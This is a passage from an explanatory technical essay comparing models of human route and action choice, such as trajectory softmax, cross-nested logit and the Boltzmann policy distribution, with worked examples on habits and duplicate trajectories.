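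*Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* treats finding the groups as an optimisation problem over trees, which can have groups within groups. Either way, the analyst learns about the particular options in the data. To predict behaviour at a new obstacle, the model would also need a rule for assigning new trajectories to groups, which again requires a measure of similarity.

### Trajectories that belong to several groups

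Many trajectories are hard to sort into groups. For example, a walk may share its first half with a walk through the park and its second half with a walk past the shops. Zandonati and colleagues face the same problem when a motion towards a goal also passes through an intermediate region and so fits two outlines. They add up the motion's probabilities under all the outlines it fits.

Peter Vovsha's cross-nested logit (1997) lets an option belong to several groups in proportions that add up to one. In the version for routes, every road is a group containing all the routes that use it. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) divides each route among its roads' groups according to each road's share of the route's total cost.

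In the three-path network, each overlapping path then belongs to the shared road with weight $1-\theta$ and to its own branch with weight $\theta$. If these proportions multiply each path's weight before the scaling by $\lambda$, the separate path has probability

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{\lambda}(1-\theta)+2\theta}$$

The overlap now appears in the formula. At $\lambda=1$ the result is one third, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes $1/(2+\theta)$, the same as in path-size logit. At $\theta=0.1$ that limit is 0.48, compared with 0.45 for the probit, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.2 matches the probit. Tinessa and colleagues found something similar on their test networks, where this model and related ones came appreciably closer to the probit once they put lower bounds on the nesting parameters. In principle each road could have its own $\lambda$, but a large network has far too many roads to estimate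 a separate value for each.

Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that if the analyst can choose the groups, the proportions and $\lambda$ freely, cross-nested logit can reproduce any set of choice probabilities in which every option has some chance of being chosen, so a good fit is not evidence that people think in those groups. The usual restriction to $\lambda\le1$ may not help much, because the restricted models can still approximate any model in which people maximise randomly varying utilities, as Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire showed in 2013. The model makes testable predictions only if something other than the choices fixes the groups, as a road map does when drivers choose routes.

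## What changes when people are modelled as choosing policies?

All the models so far, from the plain softmax to cross-nested logit, predict each walk without using the person's earlier walks. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) begins with an example where this goes wrong. A person walks to work every day by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but the person takes A on the first four days. Most observers would expect A on day five, yet the trajectory softmax still predicts B with high confidence.

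Laidlaw and Dragan propose applying the softmax to *policies* instead of trajectories. A policy is a rule such as "at the front door, take A nine days out of ten". They wanted to capture habits. Whether the change also deals with near-duplicates is a separate question.

### Why the trajectory softmax cannot learn a habit

We can treat the whole run of days as one long trajectory and split its return into the part the commuter has already earned and the part still to come. The probability of a particular future, given the past, is then

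$$P(\text{future}\mid\text{past})=\frac{e^{\beta R_{\text{past}}}\,e^{\beta R_{\text{future}}}}{\sum_{\text{future}'}e^{\beta R_{\text{past}}}\,e^{\beta R_{\text{future}'}}}=\frac{e^{\beta R_{\text{future}}}}{\sum_{\text{future}'}e^{\beta R_{\text{future}'}}}$$

The factor from past reward appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The futures still open to her, and their rewards, depend only on her current state, so given that state, her next action is independent of everything she did before. The model is equivalent to a single policy, the maximum-entropy policy, which the log-sum recursion computes.

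For example, suppose that there is no route C, B is better than A by one point, and $\beta=1$. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.27 on day one and gives four days of A in a row a probability of only 0.005. Even after those four days, it still gives A a probability of 0.27 on day five.

The derivation assumes that the observer knows both the reward and $\beta$. If either is uncertain, a person's past behaviour becomes informative about what they will do next. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, uses a softmax model for shoppers whose preferences and rationality may change over time, and uses their past movements to predict where they will go.

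But learning $\beta$ would not lead the observer to expect A. Four trips by the worse route suggest a low $\beta$, and even at $\beta=0$ the model gives A a probability of only one half. Learning the reward would work, because the observer would conclude that the commuter prefers A. She may, perhaps because A is prettier, but if she takes it out of habit, the observer has learned a false preference and will apply it to other streets. Laidlaw and Dragan add that a reward model flexible enough to explain any behaviour is equivalent to imitation learning, which trains a program to copy recorded behaviour and needs a lot of data.

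### A distribution over policies

In the *Boltzmann policy distribution* (BPD), a person draws one policy and keeps it. Better policies are exponentially more likely:

$$p(\pi)\;\propto\;\mu(\pi)\,e^{\beta J(\pi)},\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return of someone who follows policy $\pi$. The discount rate $\gamma$ is slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. The reference measure $\mu$ is now a measure over policies.

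Past actions now matter because they are evidence about which policy the person drew. After the observer has seen actions $a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\pi\mid\text{past})\;\propto\;p(\pi)\prod_{i<t}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

To predict the next action, the observer averages $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ over this posterior. The reward never changes during the update, so the observer can learn that the commuter takes A without concluding that she prefers it.

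Laidlaw and Dragan argue that people tend to act the same way in the same state, whether from fixed biases, muscle memory or limited capacity for calculation, and they cite psychological research on the consistency of behaviour. The BPD still allows for inconsistent behaviour. Choosing a route by coin toss every morning is also a policy, and observing a commuter alternate between routes will shift the posterior towards it.

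### How much repetition the model expects

The reference measure determines how consistent people are before the observer has any data. Laidlaw and Dragan draw the action probabilities in each state independently from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. With two routes, the density of the probability $p$ of taking A is

$$\mu(p)\;\propto\;p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$$

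When the concentration $\alpha$ is 1, every value of $p$ is equally likely. Below 1, values near 0 and 1 are the most likely, so most people nearly always take the same route. At $\alpha=0.2$, the value used in most of the experiments, about two thirds of policies choose one of the two routes at least 90% of the time, compared with a fifth at $\alpha=1$. When $\alpha$ is large, people choose almost evenly at random every day.

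If the routes are equally good, every policy has the same return and only the reference measure matters. After $k$ trips, all by the same route, the probability of another trip by that route is

$$\frac{k+\alpha}{k+2\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.2$ this is 0.86 after one trip and 0.95 after four. At $\alpha=1$ the figures are 0.67 and 0.83, and at $\alpha=10$ they are 0.52 and 0.58.

If A is worse than B, the reward counteracts the habit to a degree that depends on how many commutes the expected return includes. The table gives the predicted probability of A at $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, without discounting.

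| Model | Before any trips | After one trip by A | After four trips by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory softmax, A one point worse | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| BPD, routes equally good | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| BPD, A one point worse, return counts one commute | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| BPD, A one point worse, return counts ten commutes | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

In the last row, always taking A loses ten points in total, so the BPD initially gives that habit almost no probability. In the trajectory softmax, the number of days doesn't affect the prediction for any one day, because each day's reward contributes a separate factor. When a choice recurs often, the same $\beta$ therefore describes a more careful person in the BPD than in the softmax, so a modeller who switches between the two has to choose $\beta$ again.

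Laidlaw and Dragan also argue that people take similar actions in *similar* states, but their reference measure treats all states as independent. Actions in one state are therefore informative about another only if the expected return links the two. Suppose the commuter passes two identical obstacles on her way, and left and right are equally good at both. After she has gone right at the first obstacle on four days, the exact BPD gives right a probability of 0.95 at that obstacle but still 0.5 at the second. A neural network that approximates the BPD may also give right a higher probability at the second obstacle, but that departs from the BPD's definition.

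### Computing the distribution

The trajectory softmax reduces to one policy, whereas the BPD is a distribution over all policies. Even a small grid has far too many policies to list, because each one specifies action probabilities for every state. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore train a neural network to generate policies. The network takes the current state and a *latent vector* $z$, a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and returns action probabilities. Each $z$ corresponds to one policy, so drawing a new $z$ amounts to drawing a new person. They used two numbers for a small grid, where each came to control a recognisable habit, and 1,000 for the game in their main experiments.

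Training has to make the network's distribution over policies, $q$, as close as possible to the BPD. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim q}\big[\beta J(\pi)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the reference measure scaled to add up to one. The BPD's own normaliser is a constant and drops out. The first term rewards policies that earn a high return. The second keeps them as varied as the reference measure, which prevents the network from producing the best policy for every $z$. Up to a constant, it is the entropy of the distribution over policies.

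PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from the earlier experiments on continuous actions, improves the first term. The second is hard to calculate, so a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates it. The discriminator sees behaviour from the generated policies and from policies drawn from the reference measure, and it learns to give high scores to the generated ones. Once fully trained, its score for a policy is

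$$d(\pi)=\log\frac{q(\pi)}{p_{\text{base}}(\pi)}$$

and the average score over generated policies is exactly the divergence. The first network then trains to maximise $\beta J(\pi)-d(\pi)$, and the two networks take turns. In practice, the discriminator sees sequences of only ten states and actions, because longer sequences made training unstable. It may therefore miss a lack of variety that would show only over longer stretches.

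To predict a person's next action, the observer needs to know which values of $z$ fit what the person has done so far. Laidlaw and Dragan try two methods. The first, *variational inference*, approximates the posterior over $z$ by an independent normal distribution for each component of $z$, and updates these distributions after every action. This is slow, and it cannot represent a posterior with two separate peaks, such as "she either always goes left or always goes right". The second method avoids computing the posterior. They sample 50,000 policies, run each for one episode, and train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict every action from the ones before it. To do this well, the transformer has to use earlier actions as evidence about the policy, so it learns to approximate the Bayesian prediction.

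None of these steps uses human data. The modeller supplies the environment, the reward, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The PyPI page for the published code, *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describes $1/\beta$ as measuring how irrational the person is and $\alpha$ as measuring how inconsistent they are. Laidlaw and Dragan set $\beta$ to 10 for both the BPD and the trajectory softmax because lower values led to returns near zero.

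### Simulated apple pickers

In the first test, simulated people in a small grid carried apples from a tree to a basket, walking back and forth around an obstacle. Each person had a usual side for the way out and a usual side for the way back. A "consistency" between 0.5 and 1 set how often they kept to these. At 0.5 they picked a side at random on every trip, and at 1 they always took their usual side.

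Laidlaw and Dragan scored the predictions by *cross-entropy*, the average negative log of the probability a model gave to the action a person took, so lower is better. The BPD scored better than the trajectory softmax at every level of consistency and did best with the most consistent people.

The BPD's advantage at 0.5 cannot come from learning a preferred side, since these people had none. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute it to the simulated people always walking straight to the tree and straight back. The BPD learned that they never turned round, while the softmax kept assigning some probability to their doing so. This presumably also explains some of the BPD's lead at higher consistencies.

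### Real players in a shared kitchen

The main test used recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. The recordings, which Micah Carroll and colleagues had collected for earlier work, covered three kitchen layouts. Each episode lasted about three minutes, or 1,200 time steps, and at each step the models had to predict which of six actions a player would take next.

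For comparison, Laidlaw and Dragan trained a model by *behaviour cloning*, which learns from recorded play what action people take in each state. They trained it on other recordings of the same layouts. The BPD had only the reward, the rules of the game and the current player's actions so far.

The trajectory softmax did no better than random guessing in any of the three layouts, and neither did a model of optimal play. The BPD with the transformer predicted almost as well as the cloned model. Variational inference did worse, as expected from its restricted posterior. Predictions also got worse in every layout when $\alpha$ was 1 instead of 0.2, which supports the assumption that players are consistent. In one example from each layout, a player repeatedly took the same poor action in the same state. The BPD came to predict that action, while the softmax kept predicting a different one.

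An appendix to the paper makes these results less clear-cut. More than half of the players' actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well by predicting that players would stand still. Laidlaw and Dragan checked this with a version of the BPD that ignored reward and learned only from the player's actions so far. Across all actions, it did about as well as both the full BPD and the cloned model.

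They then removed the "stay" actions and compared the models again. The version without reward now predicted poorly, so knowing the reward clearly helps to predict people's other actions. The trajectory softmax improved, although the BPD and the cloned model were still better. Its chance-level performance with the "stay" actions included is therefore partly due to how often people pause. The BPD picked the correct action slightly less often than the cloned model, despite a similar cross-entropy.

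The choice of $\beta$ may have made the softmax look worse too. Laidlaw and Dragan chose $\beta$ so that the simulated players would still succeed at the game, rather than fitting it to human play. Cross-entropy heavily penalises a model that is confident and wrong. The softmax guesses at random when $\beta=0$, so had $\beta$ been fitted to human play, the softmax would have done at least as well as chance on the data used for fitting.

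Another comparison tested whether any program that learns during the episode would predict the player as well as the BPD. A network with random initial settings learned to copy the player, updating after every action. It generally predicted less well, particularly without hand-made descriptions of the game state. Three minutes of play were too little to learn from scratch, but enough to select among policies that already made sense for the task.

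### Cooperating with a simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also used each human model to train a "robot" player. The robot trained with partners generated by the model, and for the BPD the partner was a new random policy in every episode. They then tested the robots with a stand-in for real people, a policy cloned from recordings not used in training.

Robots trained with the trajectory softmax tended to do badly. Those trained with the BPD did better in all three layouts and did nearly as well as robots trained with a model cloned from human data, though they fell short in one layout.

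Robots that remembered their partner's past actions did about as well as robots that didn't, even though the BPD makes those actions informative and memory should therefore help. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that robots with memory are hard to train. Direct training had failed, so they gave the robot the internal state of a network they had already trained to predict actions.

The test may also have understated how much memory helps a robot, because that depends on its partners having individual habits. The stand-in was a single policy that imitated many people at once, so where one person always went left and another always went right, it would tend to mix the two.

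Later experiments suggest that adapting to a partner can improve an agent's performance. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an Overcooked agent that identifies its partner's type during play and adjusts its strategy. The agent outperformed existing methods with simulated partners and did well with human ones.

### Rewards inferred from habits

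The reward was known in all these experiments. Laidlaw and Dragan hope that a model that predicts people better will also infer their rewards better, but they left this for later work.

To see how much the inference would change, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the commuter prefers A by one point or B by one point, and then sees her take A. With $\beta=1$, $\alpha=0.2$ and a return that counts one commute, the observer's beliefs that she prefers A are as follows.

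| Trips by A | Trajectory softmax | BPD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The trajectory softmax treats every trip as a fresh decision, so the evidence accumulates without limit. Under the BPD, the trips may all come from one habit, so the belief never exceeds 0.73 however often she repeats the route. The softmax infers the same value from a single trip. The BPD's limit seems right for someone who chose a route years ago and hasn't thought about it since, but much too cautious for someone who weighs up the routes every morning. If the return counts more commutes, the limit rises, because a habit that lowers the return becomes harder to explain without a preference.

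Better prediction of behaviour does not guarantee better inference of rewards either. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows theoretically that a small error in the human model can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under some assumptions, the error in the reward should be small on average. A better model like the BPD will therefore probably help, but confirming this would require a direct test on people whose rewards are known.

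### When people change their minds

The BPD assumes that a person keeps one policy for as long as the observer watches. Suppose a commuter with two equally good routes takes A 20 times and then switches to B for good. By the formula above, she would have to take B 20 times before the two routes were equally likely under the model.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) shows this kind of failure in Overcooked, with a different model that also infers a partner's strategy from play. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through an episode with one using another strategy, an agent with a static belief update never recovered from its strong initial conclusion. A BPD in which people occasionally draw a new policy would adapt faster, but it would make weaker predictions for people who never change.

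### Later models of consistent behaviour

Researchers have cited the BPD since 2022 but have mostly built other models. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Lerner (2024) cites it as research on systematic suboptimality but makes a smaller change, letting $\beta$ vary from state to state. This can describe someone who is careless at one corner. But if B is better there, A cannot be more likely than B for any non-negative $\beta$, so the model cannot represent the commuter's habit.

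*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) explains consistent mistakes by a limit on how much a person plans. Its model infers each person's limit together with their goals. In tasks involving routes, conversation and chess, the model predicted behaviour at least as well as Boltzmann models, and the inferred limits correlated with players' skill. A planning limit can explain why an error recurs, whereas the BPD only records that it does.

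*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also represents a person by a random vector, but learns the distribution of vectors from recorded play. It trains a network to compress episodes of Overcooked, played by people or simulated players, into vectors and to generate new partners from them. The paper tested agents trained with these partners on 80 people rather than on a cloned stand-in. In a complex kitchen, agents trained with generated partners scored 88, compared with 64 for agents trained directly with the simulated players whose recordings were used to train the network. This supports training with a wide distribution of policies, but not the BPD's weighting by exponentiated return.

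Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, also combine reward with human data. They first train a network to play Overcooked nearly optimally, then continue training it on recordings of people, because they assume that people are closer to optimal than to random. In simulations, this method needed far less human data than starting from a random network, and the resulting models worked better in new kitchens. However, it produces a single policy for people in general, so it doesn't provide a distribution over policies from which to infer one person's habits.

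*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bayesian inference over policies but drops the reward. A language model writes many short Python programs that could explain what a person has done, and Bayes' rule weights them by how well they fit. The prior is meant to favour shorter programs, so brevity has the role that expected return has in the BPD. In a grid world, the method predicted people's next actions about as accurately as other people did. The participants had been told to act out set routines, such as patrolling the grid, so their behaviour suited the method. Human observers were still much better at predicting some routines with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

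Laidlaw and Dragan later compared human models in a much larger setting, where an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) evaluated eight models, not including the BPD. The table shows three of the eight, with cross-entropy measured on people who built alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy | Share of house complete after 10 minutes |
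|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone, approximating the trajectory softmax | 12.23 | 99% |
| Cloned from human data | 1.89 | 41% |
| Cloned, then combined with planning for reward | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A cross-entropy of 12.23 means that the model gave people's actions a typical probability of about one in 200,000, compared with 15% for the cloned model. But the cloned model built far too slowly because its small errors accumulated. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined model to train their assistant.

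They also found that a cloned model with memory predicted people better than one that saw only the current state. One reason they give is that a model with memory can represent a mixture of policies and so capture differences in skill between people. The BPD uses the same idea, but the cloned model's mixture came from 18 recorded episodes by five people, not from weighting policies by their exponentiated returns.

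Researchers also still use the trajectory softmax to infer rewards. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) cite the BPD among richer models of people but assume that their demonstrations follow the softmax. They account for one kind of systematic error by giving each feature its own $\beta$, which is zero for features the person ignores. For example, someone who carries a mug carefully past a laptop but never thinks about the people nearby will make the same mistake every time. Their robot detects which features the person neglected in the demonstrations and asks about them.

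## Does a distribution over policies stop duplicates from counting?

Laidlaw and Dragan present the Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) as a way to account for systematic errors, such as a commuter's habit of taking the longer route. They don't discuss IIA or near-duplicates, so the results below follow from the BPD's definition and are not findings from their paper. Whether duplicates count depends on where the copies branch off and which actions the modeller lists.

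### Counting policies instead of paths

The BPD is easiest to analyse when the concentration $\alpha$ in its reference measure is very small. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, a Dirichlet distribution with equal weights on $n$ actions gives each action a $1/n$ chance of being the one that the person always takes (Montúfar and Rauh, 2012, *Scaling of Model Approximation Errors and Expected Entropy Distances*). In this limit, people never randomise, and all deterministic policies have the same weight before reward is taken into account.

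In the three-path network, a traveller can take the lone road or the shared road at the start, and either of two branches at the fork, so there are four deterministic policies. A policy specifies what she would do at the fork even if she never gets there, so two policies take the lone road and only one takes each overlapping path. If all returns are equal, the lone path has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the split many people find intuitive.

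But the BPD reaches this split only because duplicate policies happen to offset the duplicate paths. The two policies that take the lone road produce the same walk and differ only in a choice that the traveller never makes, so they are duplicates. If we merged them, three policies would remain and each path would have probability 1/3, as in the trajectory softmax.

The same counting works in any deterministic environment for a trajectory that never visits a state twice. Let $n(s)$ be the number of actions in state $s$. A deterministic policy produces the trajectory $\xi$ if it picks the right action in every state along the way, and it can do anything elsewhere. The share of policies that do this is the product of $1/n(s)$ over the states where $\xi$ takes an action. All these policies have the return of $\xi$, so

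$$P(\xi)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{\prod_{s\in\xi}n(s)}$$

This is a trajectory softmax with a different reference measure. Each trajectory's starting weight is the probability of following it by choosing uniformly at random in every state.

It is also the path formula of the choice-aversion model at $\kappa=1$. Knies and colleagues reduce a path's utility by $\kappa\log n(s)$ at each junction after the start. The factor for the start is the same for every path, so it cancels. In this limit, the BPD therefore has the same faults as that model, because its correction ignores the length of the overlap and depends on the direction of travel.

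Ziebart and colleagues' objection to the best-continuation model also applies here, because paths with few forks gain probability for no good reason. Suppose each overlapping path is half a point better than the lone one. At $\beta=1$, the lone path still has probability 38%, while the overlapping paths have 31% each.

If all returns are equal, a larger $\alpha$ doesn't affect the first trip, because the average probability of each action is still $1/n(s)$. If returns differ, a larger $\alpha$ weakens the influence of reward. When the lone path is one point better and $\beta=1$, its probability is 73% in the limit of small $\alpha$ and 67% at $\alpha=0.2$. It falls towards 50% as $\alpha$ grows and everyone's policy becomes closer to uniformly random.

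### Copies in the same state

Now suppose a walker can go left or take one of three near-identical trajectories on the right, and all four trajectories separate at the first step. The starting state has four actions, so each trajectory has probability 1/4 if the returns are equal, as in the trajectory softmax.

The BPD does reduce the effect of duplicates when the same choice recurs. Under the softmax, the probability that she goes left ten days in a row is about one in a thousand with one trajectory on each side. Two extra copies on the right reduce it to about one in a million, because the copies count again every day. Under the BPD with $\alpha=0.2$, the probability is 31% without the extra copies and 6% with them. Since she mostly keeps to one policy, the copies matter a great deal when she forms a habit and much less afterwards.

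### The square and the passage again

The grid example shows how much the result depends on the list of actions. A walker can cross an open square by any of 70 shortest paths or take one covered passage of the same length. From the starting corner she can step east, step north or enter the passage. The table gives the passage's share among these 71 paths for a very small $\alpha$.

| Actions the modeller lists | Share of the passage |
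|---|---|
| Only steps towards the far corner | 1/3 |
| Every passable direction, including back | 0.40 |
| All four directions everywhere, including into walls | 1/71 |

In the last row, every state has four actions. Every eight-step path therefore has the same factor, $4^{-8}$, which cancels, and the square beats the passage by 70 to 1, as in the plain softmax. The useless option of walking into a wall, available at every step of the passage, has removed the whole correction. (Policies that walk into walls or in circles never reach the far corner, so they earn poor returns and we can leave them out.)

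Simulated agents often have the same actions in every state. In the kitchen game that Laidlaw and Dragan used, players had six actions at every step. The correction would cancel there too for trajectories of equal length that repeat no state, so the BPD's good predictions in that game are no evidence that it handles duplicates well.

### Splitting the weight among copies

A modeller who knows which actions are copies can correct the reference measure by giving left the Dirichlet weight $\alpha$ and each of the three right-hand actions $\alpha/3$, instead of giving all four $\alpha$. This relies on what Montúfar and Rauh call the aggregation property: the sum of several actions' probabilities has the same distribution as the probability of a single action with their combined weight. The total probability of going right therefore has the same distribution as if there were one right-hand action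 with weight $\alpha$.

If the three copies are equally good, left again gets probability 1/2 when both sides have the same return. Even if one side is better, the predictions about which side she takes match those of a model without copies, after any number of trips and at any $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The repair also works in the other direction. In the small-$\alpha$ formula, unequal weights replace $1/n(s)$ with the action's share of the total weight in its state. If the shared road in the three-path network gets two thirds of the weight at the start, each path has probability 1/3, as in the plain softmax. So a modeller who treats people as choosing policies still has to decide how duplicates should count, by choosing the weights, and needs to know beforehand which actions are copies.

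Splitting the weight also implies more rigid habits, because each trajectory's weight is smaller. Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and the walker has taken one of the right-hand trajectories once. If she goes right again, the probability that she repeats the same trajectory is 75% with equal weights and 89% with split weights. Someone who always passes on the right probably varies her footsteps more than that.

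### Dependence over time and between options

The trajectory softmax assumes that a person's choices on different days are independent once the reward is known, and that similar options have independent noise. The BPD drops the first assumption, and models such as nested logit drop the second.

A road closure shows the difference. Suppose the walker takes the same right-hand trajectory on four days, and then a van blocks it. Most people would expect her to take the trajectory next to it. The table gives the predicted probability that she goes left, with equal returns and $\alpha=0.2$. The values after the closure come from rescaling the remaining probabilities in her policy to add up to one.

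| Model | Before any trips | After four trips by one right-hand trajectory | After a van blocks that trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory softmax | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Nested logit, $\lambda=0.25$ | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| BPD, equal weights | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| BPD, split weights | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| BPD, side first and footsteps second | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The ordinary BPD learns that she takes one particular trajectory, but not that she goes right. In a Dirichlet distribution, the probability of one action gives no information about how the remaining probability is divided among the other actions. Once the van blocks her usual trajectory, the model therefore predicts that the three remaining actions are equally likely. Splitting the weights makes this prediction worse, because left then has three times the weight of each remaining copy.

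The last row uses a reference measure with two levels. One Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=0.2$ sets how often she goes left or right, and another, with a higher concentration, sets how she divides her right-hand trips among the three trajectories. This makes her habit a preference for a side rather than for an exact trajectory. If the second concentration is 10, the predicted probability that she repeats the exact footsteps on a right-hand trip is only 41%, even after she has done so four times.

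To extend this to whole walks, the modeller would have to group similar actions in every state and let a habit at one obstacle carry over to similar obstacles. Policies that differ only in states the person never reaches should also stop counting separately. The modeller could try dividing each policy's weight by the number of policies that behave similarly, as LESS does with trajectories, but this would again require a measure of similarity.

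No published version of the BPD appears to do all this. Lerner's model with a state-dependent $\beta$ doesn't help with duplicates either, because equally good copies in the same state have equal probabilities at every $\beta$.

### Models with both kinds of dependence

Choice modellers already have models with both kinds of dependence, although they usually attribute consistent behaviour to tastes instead of habits. In a *mixed logit*, people differ in their reward weights. *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018) describes the usual version, in which each person's weights stay the same across all their choices. This makes a person's repeated choices depend on each other and relaxes IIA for the population as a whole.

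One example is the mixed population that could explain the grid study's result, in which half of the walkers prefer left by 2.5 points and half prefer right by 2.5 points. In the situations in the table, this model gives left probabilities of 0.41, 0.03 and 0.04. The walker's four trips are evidence that she prefers the right-hand side, so the model gives a high probability to her staying there when the van arrives.

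Hess, Bierlaire and Polak's *Mixed GEV modelling of mode-choice* (2005) combined fixed personal tastes with nested logit. It used 6,870 answers from a Swiss survey in which each traveller made nine hypothetical choices between car, rail and a proposed high-speed underground train. Compared with a plain softmax, nested logit alone raised the log-likelihood by 122 points, personal tastes alone by 230, and the two together by 302.

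The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the two additions partly explain the same behaviour. With the nest in the model, one of the five tastes no longer varied significantly between people. Hess and colleagues warn that leaving out either effect can create false evidence for the other. For example, two colours of bus may seem to share noise only because some people like buses and others don't. When the researchers let rail belong to two groups, they had serious trouble estimating the model and could recover only one taste that varied between people.

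*Capturing Correlation in Route Choice Models using Subnetworks* (Frejinger and Bierlaire, 2006) added a random term for each of five stretches of main road in Borlänge. All routes that use a stretch share its term, even if they use different parts of it and never overlap. The model fitted 1,693 observations from 24 vehicles considerably better than path-size logit did, and the path-size correction was no longer significant once the shared terms were included. If each driver kept the same draws from trip to trip, the shared terms would also make that driver's choices consistent over time. Frejinger and Bierlaire cite a 2001 study by Han that used a mixed logit to investigate correlation between drivers' repeated choices.

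The mixed recursive logit in *Capturing correlation with a mixed recursive logit model for activity-travel scheduling* (Zimmermann, Blom Västberg and colleagues, 2018) may be the closest model for whole trajectories. It represents a person's schedule of activities and trips as a path through a network of times and places. Zimmermann and colleagues report that it predicted held-out data better and that they could estimate it in reasonable time on a realistically sized application.

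In a mixed logit, the walker's four trips would still reflect a preference for the right-hand side, whereas in a BPD with grouped actions they could reflect habit. Hess and colleagues tested for inertia, a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and found no significant effect, but nine hypothetical questions in a survey give people little chance to form a habit. A better test would change the rewards after people had settled into a routine, for example by making the left-hand side clearly faster, and record how long they kept going right.

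## When is it right to count every trajectory?

More people sometimes go through a wide passage than a narrow one because the wide one has more good trajectories. A walker who sways may miss a narrow gap and drift into a wide one, or she may choose the wide one because she knows that she sways. In either case, a model that merged the good trajectories would predict badly.

### Noise in carrying out a plan

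In Zhang and colleagues' task, softmax agents wrongly preferred a state that always cost one point to one where a number within 0.1 of zero earned a point and any other number lost 20. That preference can be right for an agent that can't control its number precisely. The riskier state is worthwhile only if the agent lands within 0.1 of zero more than 90% of the time. If the agent aims for zero with a normally distributed error, it should accept the certain loss once the error's standard deviation exceeds about 0.06.

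Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, gives the example of a drunken spider that can walk home over a narrow bridge or take a longer way round a lake. A sober spider should take the bridge, but a drunk one would probably fall in, so it should walk round. For a certain class of such problems, Kappen shows that the lowest expected cost from a given position is exactly a log-sum over trajectories:

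$$J=-\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{-C(\xi)/\lambda}\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ is the average over the trajectories the walker would follow under random pushes alone, and $C(\xi)$ is the cost of a trajectory, excluding steering effort. In one dimension, $\lambda$ is the variance of the pushes per unit of time multiplied by the weight on steering effort. Because $\lambda$ replaces $1/\beta$, $\beta$ is no longer a free parameter, and halving the variance doubles $\beta$.

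Suppose a wall ahead of the walker has two small openings, equally far to her left and right, and one is twice as wide as the other. If the way onward from both is equally good, the formula implies that a walker who steers perfectly passes through the wide one two thirds of the time. If the openings have the same width and she starts midway between them, having two instead of one lowers her expected cost by $\lambda\log 2$. This is the $(\log N)/\beta$ bonus that copies receive in the softmax, but here it is a real reduction, because she can use whichever opening her random motion takes her towards.

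The weights in this sum are physical, since each depends on how often random pushes alone would produce that trajectory. Painting a line down the middle of an opening would not change the weights, although a modeller might then list two options instead of one. Widening an opening also has little effect once it covers nearly everywhere she could drift. Kappen's result therefore supports a particular reference measure, which weights trajectories by how often noise produces them, but does not support counting every entry on a list.

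The result also requires special conditions. Steering must simply add to the motion, the penalty on steering must grow with the square of the effort, and the random pushes must act in the same directions as the steering and be largest where the penalty is smallest.

### Safety and open options

Pointing experiments suggest that people allow for their own unsteadiness when they aim. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* reports that when a penalty area lies next to a target, people aim away from the penalty area. According to *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning*, earlier studies found that these aim points were nearly the best possible given each person's variability. But Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, describe the evidence as unsettled, because in other studies people aimed far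 from the best point, even after long practice. In their experiment, 120 people made eye movements to a bar that was half reward and half penalty. Those who saw their score after every movement aimed closest to the best point.

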